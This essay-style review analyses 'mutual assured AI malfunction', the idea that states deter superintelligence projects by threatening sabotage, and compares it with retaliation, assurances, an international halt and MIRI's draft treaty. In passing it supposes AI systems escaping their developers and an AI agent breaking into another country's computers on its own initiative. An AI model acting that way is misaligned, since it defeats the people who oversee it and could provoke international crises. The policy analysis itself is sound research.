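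This conflicts with Hendrycks and Khoja's view that protection costs too much to be attractive. Both views could be right at different times. The threat of sabotage would slow a developer most while it was moving its work into a bunker or rebuilding its security, because it would fall behind during that period. Once it finished, the delay would end and rivals would have fewer ways to sabotage the project. Hendrycks and Khoja claim only that defending a project would be costly "in the near term".

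Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that deterrence could work permanently, even if data centres stayed vulnerable. Progress in algorithms and hardware does not depend on large clusters in known places, so attacks on those clusters cannot stop it. As improvements accumulate and developers learn to train one model across many smaller sites, a project will eventually be able to pass today's frontier without a large data centre that others could attack. They therefore expect deterrence to slow AI progress rather than halt it.

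Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum still think deterrence by sabotage deserves study, mainly because a delay would give researchers more time to learn how to control advanced AI. But they think deterrence could also make AI harder to control, because states that deter each other may want AI systems that police their rivals and push back against them, and systems trained to prevail over a powerful opponent have strong reasons to seek power. They concede that states would train AI to favour their own interests anyway, and do not settle whether deterrence would on balance raise or lower the risk of losing control.

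## Costs, escalation and the chance that a state backs down

If sabotage mostly delays a project, MAIM can deter only states that fear delay. Abecassis argues in his MIRI essay that states would not fear it enough, because a government that expects the winner to dominate everyone else permanently has a very strong motive to press on, and losing a few months would matter little by comparison.

Iskander Rehman and his RAND colleagues raised a related objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote in their reply. A state loses its project whether it obeys the threat or defies it and suffers a successful attack, so it has little reason to obey.

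Delay matters more in a close race than either argument implies. Wildeford and Delaney estimated in 2025 that the United States led China by six months. If so, sabotage that delayed American developers by six months would erase the lead, and perhaps their chance of reaching superintelligence first. That would happen only if China's project continued at full speed. In Abecassis's tabletop exercises, each side slowed the other, which might leave the lead almost unchanged.

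Abecassis also notes, in MAIM's favour, that governments are often averse to risk, and that a leader who expected to lose a huge investment might hold back even if the gamble looked worthwhile on paper. But he doubts that anyone can rely on this, because superintelligence is so unfamiliar that fear or ambition might lead governments to take risks they would normally refuse. Private companies do most of the development, so a government might also let them continue for fear that intervening would spoil its chance of winning.

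### From denial to punishment

To outweigh the prize, Abecassis concludes, rivals would have to threaten punishment, up to a general war. The formula for a first strike, with one term added, shows how much punishment they might need. V is again the value of the prize, here superintelligence, I the cost of the project, π its chance of surviving sabotage, and D the further harm that rivals inflict if it fails. The new term, R, is whatever the state gains by holding back. The state holds back if

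πV − (1 − π)D − I < R

Suppose V is 100, I is 1 and the project has a 50% chance of surviving. With no punishment and no reward, the left side is 49 and the state goes ahead. To deter it by punishment alone, D must be more than 98, a harm about as large as the prize. If the prize is world domination, only something like a major war is that harmful. A reward worth 40 would lower the necessary punishment to 18.

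The calculation assumes that rivals cannot punish a state whose project succeeds. That is realistic if superintelligence protects its owner.

Punishment is also more likely to escalate, because an attacker who wants to cause pain has no natural stopping point and gives its victim more reason to hit back. If the aim is to disable one project, the attacker can stop once the project is disabled, and can say so.

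MAIM's proponents have not always been consistent about whether it relies on retaliation. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME essay presenting the proposal, advises the United States to make clear that a rival's destabilizing project "will provoke retaliation". Hendrycks and Khoja later insisted that MAIM does not depend on retaliation. Their version is safer, but Abecassis thinks it is too weak.

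They reply that MAIM would still be useful against a rival determined to race at any cost. The cost of protection would slow the rival down. If other states tied their threats to especially risky methods, such as an intelligence recursion, the rival might choose a less risky one. And if the rival ignored every warning, those states could treat that as proof of hostile intent and "justifiably consider sober next steps".

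The second of these benefits is the most persuasive, because it doesn't require the rival to give up. A government might well accept slower research under human direction if that made an attack less likely. The signal of hostile intent is less useful, because other states would learn from it that mild sabotage had failed but would have only the severe options that Abecassis wants to avoid. Hendrycks and Khoja do not expect states to need those options, since they doubt that any state would race regardless of the consequences if it anticipated such a response.

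### Deterring the saboteur

Wildeford and Delaney think the biggest problem with MAIM's credibility is that its attacks can themselves be deterred. China would have to consider the United States' 2018 threat to answer cyberattacks with nuclear weapons, and a missile strike on a data centre would be even more provocative. China's leaders might accept the risk of American domination, which might never happen, rather than risk starting a nuclear war.

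MAIM relies on the United States backing down because it fears war with China, but China has the same reason to fear war with the United States. The threat works only if China is more willing to take that risk. It may be, because it would be fighting for its survival as an independent power, while the United States would be fighting for supremacy. In Delaney's view, most American objectives could be met in a world where both countries remain strong. But if the United States thought that China was about to reach superintelligence first, it would also see its own survival at stake.

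In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr says he thinks neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. He also expects each side to watch the other with near-paranoid intensity, because neither could tell when the critical moment had arrived. His estimate of hundreds of targets fits a whole national industry better than a single frontier project, which might depend on one or two very large sites, but his worry about misjudgment applies to both.

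### Delaney's estimate

Delaney is one of the few participants to put numbers on the argument. He divides it into three premises:

1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. The Communist Party would fall, or China would cease to be a great power. He gives this a probability of 70%.
2. If so, China attacks American AI projects and delays them by at least six months (60%).
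3. If both of these hold, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war (60%).

The second and third figures are conditional probabilities. The 60% for American retreat is not the chance that the United States backs down in general. It applies only to a world in which China already fears for its survival and has carried out damaging attacks. Multiplying the three gives

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25

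Each figure is conditional on the earlier premises being true, so the calculation doesn't depend on Delaney's claim that the premises are largely independent. The same figures also imply the chances of the other outcomes.

| Outcome | Calculation | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| China does not expect to lose its power | 1 − 0.7 | 30% |
| China expects it but does not cause a six-month delay | 0.7 × 0.4 | 28% |
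| China causes the delay and the United States does not back down | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4 | 17% |
| China causes the delay and the United States backs down | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 | 25% |

The 17% is the most worrying number because it covers cases where China has done serious damage and the United States continues anyway, possibly while retaliating. Some of these cases would be wars, though others might only be long exchanges of cyberattacks.

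One of Delaney's reasons for the first premise is that China can follow American progress through espionage. He hesitates because the Chinese establishment may find talk of a decisive advantage too futuristic, and because influential people in China seem more sceptical than Americans that language models will lead to superintelligence. On the second, he finds the strategic case for sabotage strong but thinks it would be psychologically and institutionally hard to begin, though a war over Taiwan would make it easier. On the third, he expects the American public to care much more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominance. But hawks could portray any concession as weakness, and Washington might think China was bluffing, since China has issued many "final warnings" that came to little.

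The result is sensitive to these judgments. The product would rise to 39% if all three figures were ten percentage points higher and fall to 15% if they were ten points lower.

Two commenters on Delaney's review disagreed with him about the first premise, that China would be worried enough to sabotage American AI. One thought this more likely than Delaney did and put the chance at about 90%. This commenter expected China's government to take AI much more seriously once it had suffered attacks by AI hackers, and thought the wish to keep up with the United States would be motive enough, even without fear of total defeat. The other was much more sceptical than Delaney, and pictured a small group of ageing party officials who would find superintelligence outlandish and whose technology executives would always assure them that China was only slightly behind. These officials might keep the danger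 in mind but not be sure enough of it to start a war.

The first commenter's other figures were 95% for mild sabotage and 70% for American retreat, for a total of about 60%. This total can't be compared directly with Delaney's 25%, which looks far less favourable to MAIM. Delaney requires a delay of six months, whereas the commenter's 95% is the chance that China tries mild sabotage, whether or not it works. The commenter also gave direct strikes only a 20% chance and doubted that milder attacks would slow the United States very much.

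Delaney's definition also leaves out MAIM's greatest possible success, in which American leaders are so sure of an attack that they never race. China would then have nothing to sabotage, and the second premise would be false. Delaney recognises that expecting attacks could have this effect, but his 25% does not include it. The figure is therefore best read as the chance that Chinese attacks force the United States to slow down, rather than the chance that deterrence works.

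### Changes to the escalation ladder

Hendrycks and colleagues give an example escalation ladder with five rungs, from espionage to broader hostilities. Several of the proposed changes would make a state less likely to reach the top rung.

An escalation ladder should avoid large jumps in severity, but the proposed one has a gap between cyberattacks and missile strikes. Delaney notes that China does not seem able to strike the United States with long-range missiles that Americans could recognise as non-nuclear. A conventional attack on a data centre might therefore look like the start of a nuclear war. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to develop better cyberattacks so that they rarely need missiles, which would help as long as the cyberattacks worked.

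Gradual escalation also takes time. If a state waited six weeks after each step to see how its rival responded, it would need almost half a year to get from the first of the five rungs to the last, and a fast recursion might be over by then. States would have to shorten the pauses as the danger grew, when their leaders would most need time to think.

Governments should also tell each other in advance how they would respond. Hendrycks and colleagues want each side's readiness to attack to be common knowledge, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. A state could announce how severe its response would be but keep the method secret, because a rival that knew the method could block it. This would be better than silence, but a state that announced a response and then didn't carry it out would lose credibility.

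Narrower targets would help too, because an attack on a data centre that also serves hospitals or the armed forces would look like an attack on the country. Delaney would keep AI data centres separate from critical military and civilian infrastructure, and he and Wildeford mention an agreement to make AI development infrastructure more specialised. The example ladder from Hendrycks and colleagues does not fully follow this principle, because it includes attacks on power plants, which may also supply nearby towns.

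Remote data centres serve the same purpose, and follow the Cold War practice of placing missile silos far from large cities. An attack on a remote site would kill fewer people, so it would be easier to order. That would help deterrence, but it would also lower the barrier to an attack based on faulty intelligence.

The target also needs an acceptable way to back down. Delaney thinks the United States would be more willing to slow down if China limited its own AI development in return, and that attacks would probably provoke escalation if China were still racing ahead. He also suggests that Washington could save face by saying it was slowing down because of its own safety concerns, without admitting that it had given in to threats. The more optimistic commenter on his review thought that sabotage could itself relieve the pressure to escalate, since a government pressed to retaliate could answer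 a cyberattack with another cyberattack. Such an exchange might prevent a war, but it would not end the AI race.

### A channel for emergencies

The United States and China have taken a step towards one of these measures. They are setting up a channel through which either side can promptly warn the other about serious AI incidents. The White House announced it on 25 September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from a Russian state news agency, quotes the American treasury secretary as saying in November that the two countries were still establishing it. There is no sign that MAIM inspired the channel.

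Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, said that the US and Chinese governments would each first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on. He thought a likely trigger would be an autonomous AI agent breaking into computers in the other country.

Such a channel could prevent one kind of mistake under MAIM. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese laboratory on its own initiative, China might think that the United States had begun to sabotage its projects. American officials could use the channel to explain that the intrusion was an accident. But a saboteur that wants to issue a warning has to say that it attacked on purpose and will stop if the other side meets certain conditions. The announcement does not provide for that kind of exchange.

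The channel would also have to work in a crisis. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reports a Chinese scholar's proposal for a dedicated military hotline for AI incidents, and doubts about the existing military hotline. In February 2023, Chinese officials refused to take American calls about a suspected spy balloon. Carla Freeman, an American expert on China, says that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until the top leaders have agreed on a response, which may take days or longer. That delay might be tolerable during a slow campaign of sabotage, but not after an apparent missile launch.

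### Rewards and assurances

Offering a state an inducement, such as a share in the benefits of AI, would reduce the punishment needed to deter it, from 98 to 18 in the calculation above. Abecassis leaves inducements to further research. The reward has to depend on the state not racing, because otherwise the state could race and still collect the benefits. It also has to be guaranteed even if the other side secretly reaches superintelligence, since that side might then stop sharing.

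The leading country could offer a different kind of assurance by promising not to dominate its rivals. China would have less reason to attack if it did not expect the United States to dominate it. Delaney doubts that such a promise could bind Washington and refers to a forthcoming paper on the question. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how the United States might make such a promise believable. They define the feared outcome, "trampling", as using a decisive advantage to threaten another country's survival.

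Their model has two players, a leading state and its rival. The leading state is either restrained or aggressive, and only it knows which. It sends a signal, and the rival then decides whether to start a preventive war. If the rival holds off, the leader gains its advantage and chooses whether to exploit it. G is what an aggressive leader would gain by exploiting the advantage, and m is the cost attached to its signal.

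Suppose the leader loses m only if it breaks its promise. Exploiting its advantage then yields G − m and restraint yields zero, so even an aggressive leader keeps its word if m is at least as large as G. Now suppose the leader loses m at the start, whatever it does later. Exploiting the advantage still yields G − m, but restraint now yields −m. The loss is the same either way, so an aggressive leader will accept it, wait and then attack. In this model, sacrifices made at the start therefore reassure nobody, and only penalties for breaking the promise can work.

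Such penalties are hard to make large enough. A damaged reputation might not matter much to a country that no longer needs anyone's cooperation, and a sum of money that is huge today might be trivial once AI has transformed the economy. A country's intentions can also change, through an election or because power changes its leaders.

Patell and Guest suggest combining several modest measures. American developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into their model specifications, the documents that set out how an AI system should behave. Congress could demand a say before any first strike. That requirement would need careful wording, because a 2014 bill covered only combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, and an attack by AI-designed weapons might not meet either condition.

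In one of their more speculative mechanisms, the United States would house many of its AI chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely. If the United States broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy the chips. This resembles the vulnerability that MAIM is meant to preserve, but the penalty would not require an attack on American soil. An aggressive United States might try to take the chips back by force, but it would then have to strike its main target and the host at the same time.

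None of this is likely to satisfy a rival that is certain of American dominance and American hostility. Patell and Guest are more hopeful about a rival with doubts. In their model, war costs the rival c and trampling would cost it a larger amount L. If it thinks the chance of trampling is p, it attacks only when

p > c / L

Suppose war would be half as bad for China as being overpowered by the United States, so that China attacks if it thinks the chance of being overpowered is above 50%. It might be 80% sure that a decisive advantage is possible, 80% sure that the United States would get one, and 80% sure that the United States would then use it against China. Multiplied together, these give 51%, just enough for war. If American assurances reduced only the last figure to 60%, the total would be 38% and China would hold off. An assurance can therefore prevent an attack even if China still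 thinks the United States would probably use its advantage.

Patell and Guest object that Hendrycks and Khoja rule out trust between rivals without considering that it could be built deliberately. The objection is fair, but the measures Patell and Guest propose address only the fear of domination. Even a sincere United States could lose control of its system, and promises of good intentions would not reduce that risk.

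Assurances of this kind would also weaken MAIM. They make China less likely to threaten sabotage, which leaves the United States freer to race. Delaney therefore lists them among the policies for people who prefer an American race to a MAIM regime. For someone who wants both countries to slow down, it is more useful for the saboteur to promise the leader that it will stop attacking, and will not race ahead itself, if the leader holds back.

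### Hardening and retaliation

Wildeford and Delaney describe an opposite policy, in which the United States would harden its AI projects, hide their progress, and commit in advance to massive retaliation against anyone who attacked them. They call this risky, but think it keeps open the possibility of a decisive American victory. They also think it is not obviously riskier than MAIM would be without firm agreement on red lines and escalation. The commenter who defended MAIM called the threat of retaliation "effective hardening" and found it plausible, though destabilizing.

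The policy has the same credibility problem as the threat it is meant to defeat, because China might not believe that the United States would start a major war over a damaged training run, particularly if the United States could not prove who was responsible. Hardening would take years, and China would have the most reason to attack before it was finished. Secrecy would make an attack harder to plan, but it would also increase the fear that leads a state to consider one.

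Mazarr proposes something in between. The United States and China would formally promise not to pre-empt each other's AI progress. Each would also disperse and protect its AI infrastructure, keep up in AI development, and preserve various ways to retaliate. He thinks this is closer than MAIM to what kept the peace in the Cold War, when neither superpower could gain by striking first.

He expects superintelligence to emerge unevenly and through many small steps, so that neither country faces a single moment of defeat. If so, his plan has clear advantages, because nobody has to attack anything to keep the balance. He concedes that this could change if there were a single profound threshold. *Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that proposed MAIM, suggests that an intelligence recursion could be that threshold. A promise not to pre-empt would be hardest to keep once a rival had started one.

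## Why deterrence is treated as a stage before a halt

Mazarr and MAIM's proponents disagree about how rivals should restrain each other, but both want a lasting balance of power. Barnett and Scher think such a balance would be dangerous even if it lasted. They treat deterrence by sabotage as one of four ways governments might respond to advanced AI, and want states to move on from it to an international halt.

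### Four scenarios and their risks

The four scenarios differ in who controls AI development and what could stop it:

- Light-Touch is close to the situation in 2025, when Barnett and Scher were writing. Private companies lead, and governments interfere little.
- In a US National Project, the American government races to build superintelligence and uses its lead to control AI development everywhere.
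- Under Threat of Sabotage, which closely resembles MAIM, great powers hold back each other's AI by threatening to disrupt it.
- In Off Switch and Halt, states build the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI projects anywhere in the world. These means are the Off Switch. If states use it, the result is a Halt, a moratorium on developing and deploying frontier AI that might last decades.

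Real events would probably mix these scenarios. Barnett and Scher rate each scenario for four kinds of catastrophe: loss of control, war, misuse (such as terrorists making biological weapons with AI's help), and lock-in, in which the world gets stuck with harmful values or a permanent authoritarian regime.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
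| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgement, not the result of a survey or model, and follow mainly from their general descriptions of the scenarios. Deterrence rates fairly well on loss of control because it slows AI development, and badly on war because sabotage can escalate. A halt still gets a medium rating for lock-in because whoever could stop AI projects everywhere might abuse that power. Barnett and Scher think a treaty with the same duties for every country would reduce this danger.

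By these ratings, Threat of Sabotage is better than a US National Project on two risks and no worse on the others. Compared with Light-Touch, it is better on loss of control and misuse but worse on war. Someone who fears loss of control most, as Barnett and Scher do, could rank Threat of Sabotage second, after a halt. They still call all three options other than a halt "reckless and dangerous".

The comparison is somewhat unfair to deterrence because the risk ratings seem to be for a halt that works, although Barnett and Scher list "difficult to implement" among a halt's drawbacks. A government choosing a policy also has to consider what happens if an attempted halt fails.

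Suppose, for illustration, that the risk of catastrophe is 5% under a working halt, 30% under deterrence and 60% in an open race. If a failed attempt at a halt ends in an open race, the attempt needs a chance of success above about 55% to be better than settling for deterrence. But if deterrence stays in place when the attempt fails, the attempt is worthwhile at any chance of success. This is a good reason to treat deterrence as a stage before a halt, since states can fall back on it if negotiations fail. It assumes that the negotiations don't weaken deterrence.

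### What happens when rivals stop fearing each other

Barnett and Scher's main argument against deterrence as an end state is that it addresses countries' fear of each other rather than the danger of losing control of AI. Suppose the United States and China could credibly promise never to use a decisive advantage against each other. They would have much less reason to sabotage each other's projects, but might still rush to superintelligence for economic reasons. Barnett and Scher think this would probably be safer than an arms race, but either country could still build a misaligned system, one whose goals differ from those its makers intended, and lose control of it.

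Two countries advancing quickly at the same pace would have little reason to fear each other's lead, even if one of them was about to build an AI it couldn't control.

A simple example shows how this could happen without any hostility. Suppose a country gains 15 from building superintelligence, each project has a 10% chance of causing a global catastrophe, and a catastrophe costs every country 100. If both countries build, the chance of catastrophe is 19%. Each country's expected result is then:

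| | The rival holds back | The rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| The country holds back | 0 | −10 |
| The country builds | +5 | −4 |

The country does better by building, whether or not the rival builds. Both therefore build and end up with −4, although they would have had 0 if both had held back.

MAIM's defenders can reply that fear of losing control is one of the two motives they give for sabotage. Each country in the example loses 10 if only its rival builds, so it has a reason to threaten the rival's project even if it doesn't fear domination. Both would also gain from an agreement to hold back, which the threat of sabotage could help enforce.

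The economic rush is therefore most likely when governments underestimate the danger. If each government thought a project had only a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, it would expect to gain about 13 even if both built. It would expect to lose only 1 from its rival's project, so neither would risk a confrontation to stop the other.

But governments with so little fear of misaligned AI would not sign a moratorium either. Barnett and Scher recognise this and call support from key decision-makers the most difficult hurdle to building an Off Switch. A halt and a deterrence regime that covers loss of control both need governments to take the danger seriously, so their argument doesn't show that a halt is easier to reach.

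The long-term advantage of a halt is that a treaty can keep its limits in force after relations improve or leaders lose interest. Deterrence would weaken in the same circumstances, because a state that no longer felt threatened would stop threatening others. A lasting improvement in relations between Washington and Beijing would make war less likely, but under MAIM it would also remove much of the restraint on AI development.

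### From mutual threats to an Off Switch

The transition Barnett and Scher have in mind relies on changes that would also make deterrence more stable. States would let each other see more of their AI projects and would lengthen breakout times by limiting chips and data centres. They could then watch each other closely and stop dangerous work, which is most of what an Off Switch requires.

They offer a Cold War precedent for rivals agreeing to stay vulnerable. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences that could have undermined nuclear deterrence. Both countries were still threatening each other with destruction, but they saw a common interest in keeping the threat effective.

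Barnett and Scher favour agreements that specify which AI capabilities are a concern, keep those capabilities away from terrorists and rogue states, and leave room for stricter monitoring later. They especially want early agreements against secrecy. Without these, countries may never be able to trust that a rival has no hidden project, in which case neither deterrence nor a halt would work. For example, states could ban data centres in bunkers and start tracking AI chips before deciding whether they want a moratorium.

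Even a very transparent sabotage regime would lack some parts of an Off Switch. Under MAIM, each government decides for itself when a rival has gone too far. An Off Switch needs a legitimate authority that can order a shutdown. Barnett and Scher mention the American government, the UN Security Council or a coalition of states as candidates. It also needs different settings, so that the authority can stop one kind of activity for a few months without stopping everything for decades. A saboteur has much less control over how long the interruption lasts.

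The researchers divide a halt into three stages. States may first have to deal with an emergency, such as an AI system that has escaped from its developer. A pause of months or years would follow while governments prepared the third stage, a longer moratorium. Cyberattacks on a rival's data centres might help against a project that had become an immediate danger, but they would be a poor way to manage a moratorium that lasted for years and applied to the attacker too.

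Some policies that suit deterrence would also have to change. Delaney suggests that people who prefer MAIM to an American race should oppose "cybersecurity level 5", the strictest standard of protection, because rivals need to be able to monitor and disrupt AI projects. But a halt depends on keeping existing models and methods from spreading. If a criminal group or another country stole a powerful model during a moratorium, it could continue the research others had stopped. States would therefore have to strengthen their security as they moved towards a halt, and a rival might mistake this for preparation to break out. Letting inspectors in before tightening security would help prevent that mistake.

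Barnett and Scher also consider a route to a halt without mutual threats. The United States could pause its own projects first and use its lead to negotiate an international agreement. The sacrifice involved in pausing would show that it took the danger seriously. But the United States could safely do this only while it stayed ahead. With the six-month lead that Wildeford and Delaney estimated in 2025, it would have about six months to reach an agreement if China carried on at full speed. With a smaller lead, both countries would have to pause together, which is harder to arrange.

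The researchers do not settle what might move states from mutual threats to an agreement, but they ask how warnings about misaligned AI would differ from warnings about a shift in power. If a company lost control of an AI system and it did serious damage, both governments would learn that their own projects might be dangerous, which would make joint limits more likely. If one country suddenly acquired a powerful new weapon, the other would learn mainly that it was behind, and might respond with sabotage or by racing faster. Deterrence could therefore lead to a halt or to a war, depending on which shock came first.

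### Inspections or secrecy

Hendrycks and Khoja call deterrence "an organic pathway toward cooperation". They expect rival states to prefer a situation in which each can see and disrupt the other's projects over an all-out race that both would regard as a national emergency. Fear of sabotage would give the states a reason to accept inspections. Hendrycks and Khoja also think wary rivals would reject a voluntary halt unless they had a dependable way to detect and stop violations, so in their view the threat of sabotage has to come before an agreement.

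The threat could just as easily make states more secretive. The Cold War partly supports Hendrycks and Khoja, because the superpowers accepted monitoring while threatening each other. Barnett and Scher note that nuclear treaties relied on both each country's own observations and agreed verification. But openness is riskier under MAIM, because a list of declared data centres is also a list of targets. In the Cold War, a country with many missiles, some of them on submarines, could let its rival count its silos and still be able to strike back.

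Consider a government that intends to keep the rules. If it stays secretive, its rival may attack by mistake but will have trouble finding the right targets. If it lets inspectors in, an attack is less likely but would do more damage. Its expected loss is

chance of attack × share of the project destroyed

Suppose that under secrecy, a project has a 20% chance of an attack that would destroy 30% of it, for an expected loss of 6%. If openness cuts the chance to 5% but an attack would then destroy 90% of the project, the expected loss is 4.5% and openness is slightly better. If openness cuts the chance only to 10%, the expected loss is 9% and secrecy is better.

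A threat of sabotage makes states want inspections only if passing one makes an attack much less likely. The threatening state has to show that it will believe a clean result and act on it. A state that intends to cheat will prefer secrecy regardless, and it will be hard to distinguish from a law-abiding state that is secretive out of fear.

Iran, which Hendrycks and Khoja use as a parallel for MAIM, has both accepted and resisted inspections under pressure. In 2015, after years of sanctions and sabotage, it agreed to close inspections of its nuclear programme. The agreement also promised relief from sanctions, so pressure was not Iran's only reason to sign. In 2025, after Israel and the United States had bombed its nuclear sites, Iran suspended cooperation with international inspectors. This is only one country's history, but it suggests that pressure is more likely to produce inspections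 when it comes with a reward, and that military attacks can undo them.

The United States and China announced an emergency channel in September 2026, which shows that rivals can agree on something without threats of sabotage. But the channel is a much smaller concession than inspections, because it doesn't require either country to let the other into its laboratories.

Timing is the main difficulty. States can agree to openness most easily early on, when they have few secret projects to reveal and little fear of attack, but they then have little reason to accept the intrusion. Later they will have a strong reason to accept it but will trust each other much less. In his MIRI essay, Abecassis asks why states do not already go beyond export controls and use threats or sabotage to stop each other's AI progress, and under what circumstances they would start. If they start only when a recursion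 looks close, they may become afraid too late to set up the inspections that Hendrycks and Khoja expect fear to produce.

Barnett and Scher's early agreements are the better way to begin, because they require only modest openness before anyone makes threats. But governments have to want them. Commercial and security interests might be enough for some measures, since a government worried about terrorists or smuggling already has reasons to track AI chips. Few governments would admit foreign inspectors to their best laboratories for such reasons alone.

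### A stage, a substitute or a reserve

A commenter on LessWrong thought that states able to agree on a stable form of MAIM could probably coordinate well enough to govern AI without it. The commenter imagined an international agency, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear sites, that would check every step from the machines used to make chips to the finished data centres. The agency would also limit the size of training clusters, and a country that refused inspection would face an immediate nuclear attack.

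The objection works well against permanent deterrence but is less convincing against deterrence as a stage, because states don't have to agree on everything at the start. They could begin with spying and a few limits on construction, and learn to cooperate as they went. Even a treaty needs some response to a country that breaks it. The commenter partly allowed for this, conceding that a reduced version of MAIM might survive, closer to what people had proposed before Hendrycks and his co-authors introduced the idea. Another commentator expects the outcome to be "mutually assured cooperation".

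Mowshowitz would keep the plan in reserve. He considers it important to be able to carry it out, but he doubts that governments hold the beliefs it requires. Each would have to be confident that another major power took superintelligence seriously and would try to stop a rival's project, and that the attempt would either succeed or lead to total war. He also thinks the rewards for secretly breaking the rules would be immense.

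Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum similarly think deterrence would deserve the most attention if there were strong evidence that an AI catastrophe or a rival's decisive advantage was close, and that other ways of limiting the danger were lacking.

Governments that want to keep deterrence in reserve have to do much of the preparation early, because hidden projects and untracked chips are hard to find later. They therefore need most of the early openness that Barnett and Scher recommend, even if none of them makes a threat.

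Delaney's estimate of about 25% covers only whether a MAIM regime would appear. He treats whether it would last for years or decades as a separate question. He thinks durability "depends crucially on verification", because states that cannot tell whether their rivals are complying will feel pressure to break out before someone else does. Delaney gives no figure for durability, but if half of all such regimes lasted long enough to matter, the chance of a durable one would be about 12%.

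He does expect both countries to want good verification once they are in such a regime, which is close to Hendrycks and Khoja's organic pathway. But the methods may not be ready by then, and the pressure to break out is greatest before they work. If the transition depended on research begun after the first attacks, the regime would be weakest in its first few years.

Abecassis is less optimistic. In his MIRI essay, he points out that China openly aims to match or overtake the United States in science and technology, while some Americans see superiority in AI as a way to defend Western values. If neither country can accept being second, each will try to escape any arrangement that might keep it there. A halt would have the same problem, especially if it began while one country was clearly ahead.

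### A halt or slow joint development

Barnett and Scher still disagree with MAIM's proponents about what deterrence should lead to. Hendrycks and Khoja hope a verified regime will replace MAIM after some years, but that regime would still rest on the threat of sabotage. AI development would continue under it and could eventually include a supervised recursion. Delaney similarly describes MAIM's aim as the United States and China increasing their AI capabilities slowly and safely together under a continued threat of attack.

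Barnett and Scher want frontier AI development to stop until researchers have good reason to think it can resume safely. They accept that a halt is not a complete strategy, since humanity would still have to decide what to do afterwards. They mention a single international project, like the physics laboratory CERN, as one possibility. Both camps can therefore imagine countries eventually building advanced AI together.

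Before then, slow joint development lets work go ahead unless someone shows that it is too dangerous, while a halt stops work until someone shows that it is safe. With systems as hard to understand as today's, researchers might be unable to show either, so the burden of proof could easily decide the outcome.

Much depends on how hard alignment is. Suppose superintelligence would take T years at full speed, and researchers need A years to learn how to control it. States then have to slow development by a factor of at least

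A / T

If T is four years and A is ten, development has to run at two fifths of its normal speed, which might be possible under supervised joint development. If A is forty years, it has to run at a tenth, which would be much like a halt. Barnett and Scher think the necessary research may take decades. Someone who expects it to take a few years has much less reason to want a moratorium.

The formula treats A as fixed, but A might depend on the policy. Researchers may learn more about controlling powerful AI by studying successively stronger systems, in which case a halt would make alignment take longer. But a pause would let them study existing systems thoroughly before companies replaced them. Delaney recommends more alignment research whatever one thinks of MAIM, partly because it would shorten any pause that proved necessary.

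Slow joint development also makes it harder for a cheat to get ahead, because a secret project would have to catch up with a moving frontier instead of a fixed one. But the supervised work would produce methods that a cheat could steal, and it would itself bring dangerous systems closer. The advantage matters most to people who think the supervisors could keep control of what they built. Barnett and Scher doubt that anyone could do this with current knowledge.

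They also acknowledge that a global halt is not politically possible yet, and for now they ask states only to preserve the option by building an Off Switch. Hendrycks and Khoja could support much of the same work, since a more stable form of MAIM also needs verification. Delaney lists verification research among the policies that make sense whether or not one favours MAIM. The disagreement would become practical once inspections worked, because states would then have to decide whether to use them to approve the next, more powerful model or to forbid it.

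## Proposed agreements that keep the threat as enforcement

A halt to AI development needs a way to deal with a country that ignores it. Yudkowsky's answer in 2023 was an airstrike on the country's data centre. In his MIRI essay, Abecassis says the proposal to deter projects by sabotage assumes that, at some stage before smarter-than-human AI, other countries can see how far a project has got, and that attacking the project then would keep anyone from building such AI.

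MAIM relies on much the same assumption, but without an agreement behind the threat, which makes a large difference to the country under threat.

### Threats with and without a rule

Suppose China sees in satellite pictures that an American data centre has far more cooling than its owner has reported. Under MAIM, as Hendrycks and Khoja describe it, states would threaten any project they perceived as an imminent threat to their survival. China would therefore decide for itself what counts as a violation and whether this data centre is one. The United States could offer evidence that the site was harmless, but it would not know what China would accept, and China could keep asking for more.

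Under a treaty, the United States and China would agree beforehand how large a data centre may be and who may inspect it. The United States could clear itself of suspicion by letting inspectors in and passing a known test. If it refused, China could point to a broken promise. A Chinese attack would still be dangerous, but the United States would be less likely to mistake it for a bid for supremacy, because both sides would know which rule it enforced.

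Most of these advantages disappear when the target never signed the agreement and has no say in how others apply it, and Yudkowsky proposed his airstrike for such a country. The coalition could still publish its limits and offer inspections, which is more than MAIM guarantees. But the danger would be its only justification for an attack, as it would be for China under MAIM.

### MIRI's draft treaty

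Aaron Scher, Abecassis, Barnett and Brian Abeyta of MIRI turned the idea into a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states and form its Executive Council, which other powers might join later. A Coalition Technical Body would track chips, review training runs and propose changes to the limits.

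The treaty would forbid superintelligence, defined as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a system for that ability. Any AI development that breaks the treaty's limits without authorisation would therefore be presumed to be an attempt to build superintelligence, so an accuser would have to show only that a developer went over a limit.

The limits on training are numbers of floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps that chips perform.

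| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve |
| More than 10²⁴ operations | Illegal, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine |
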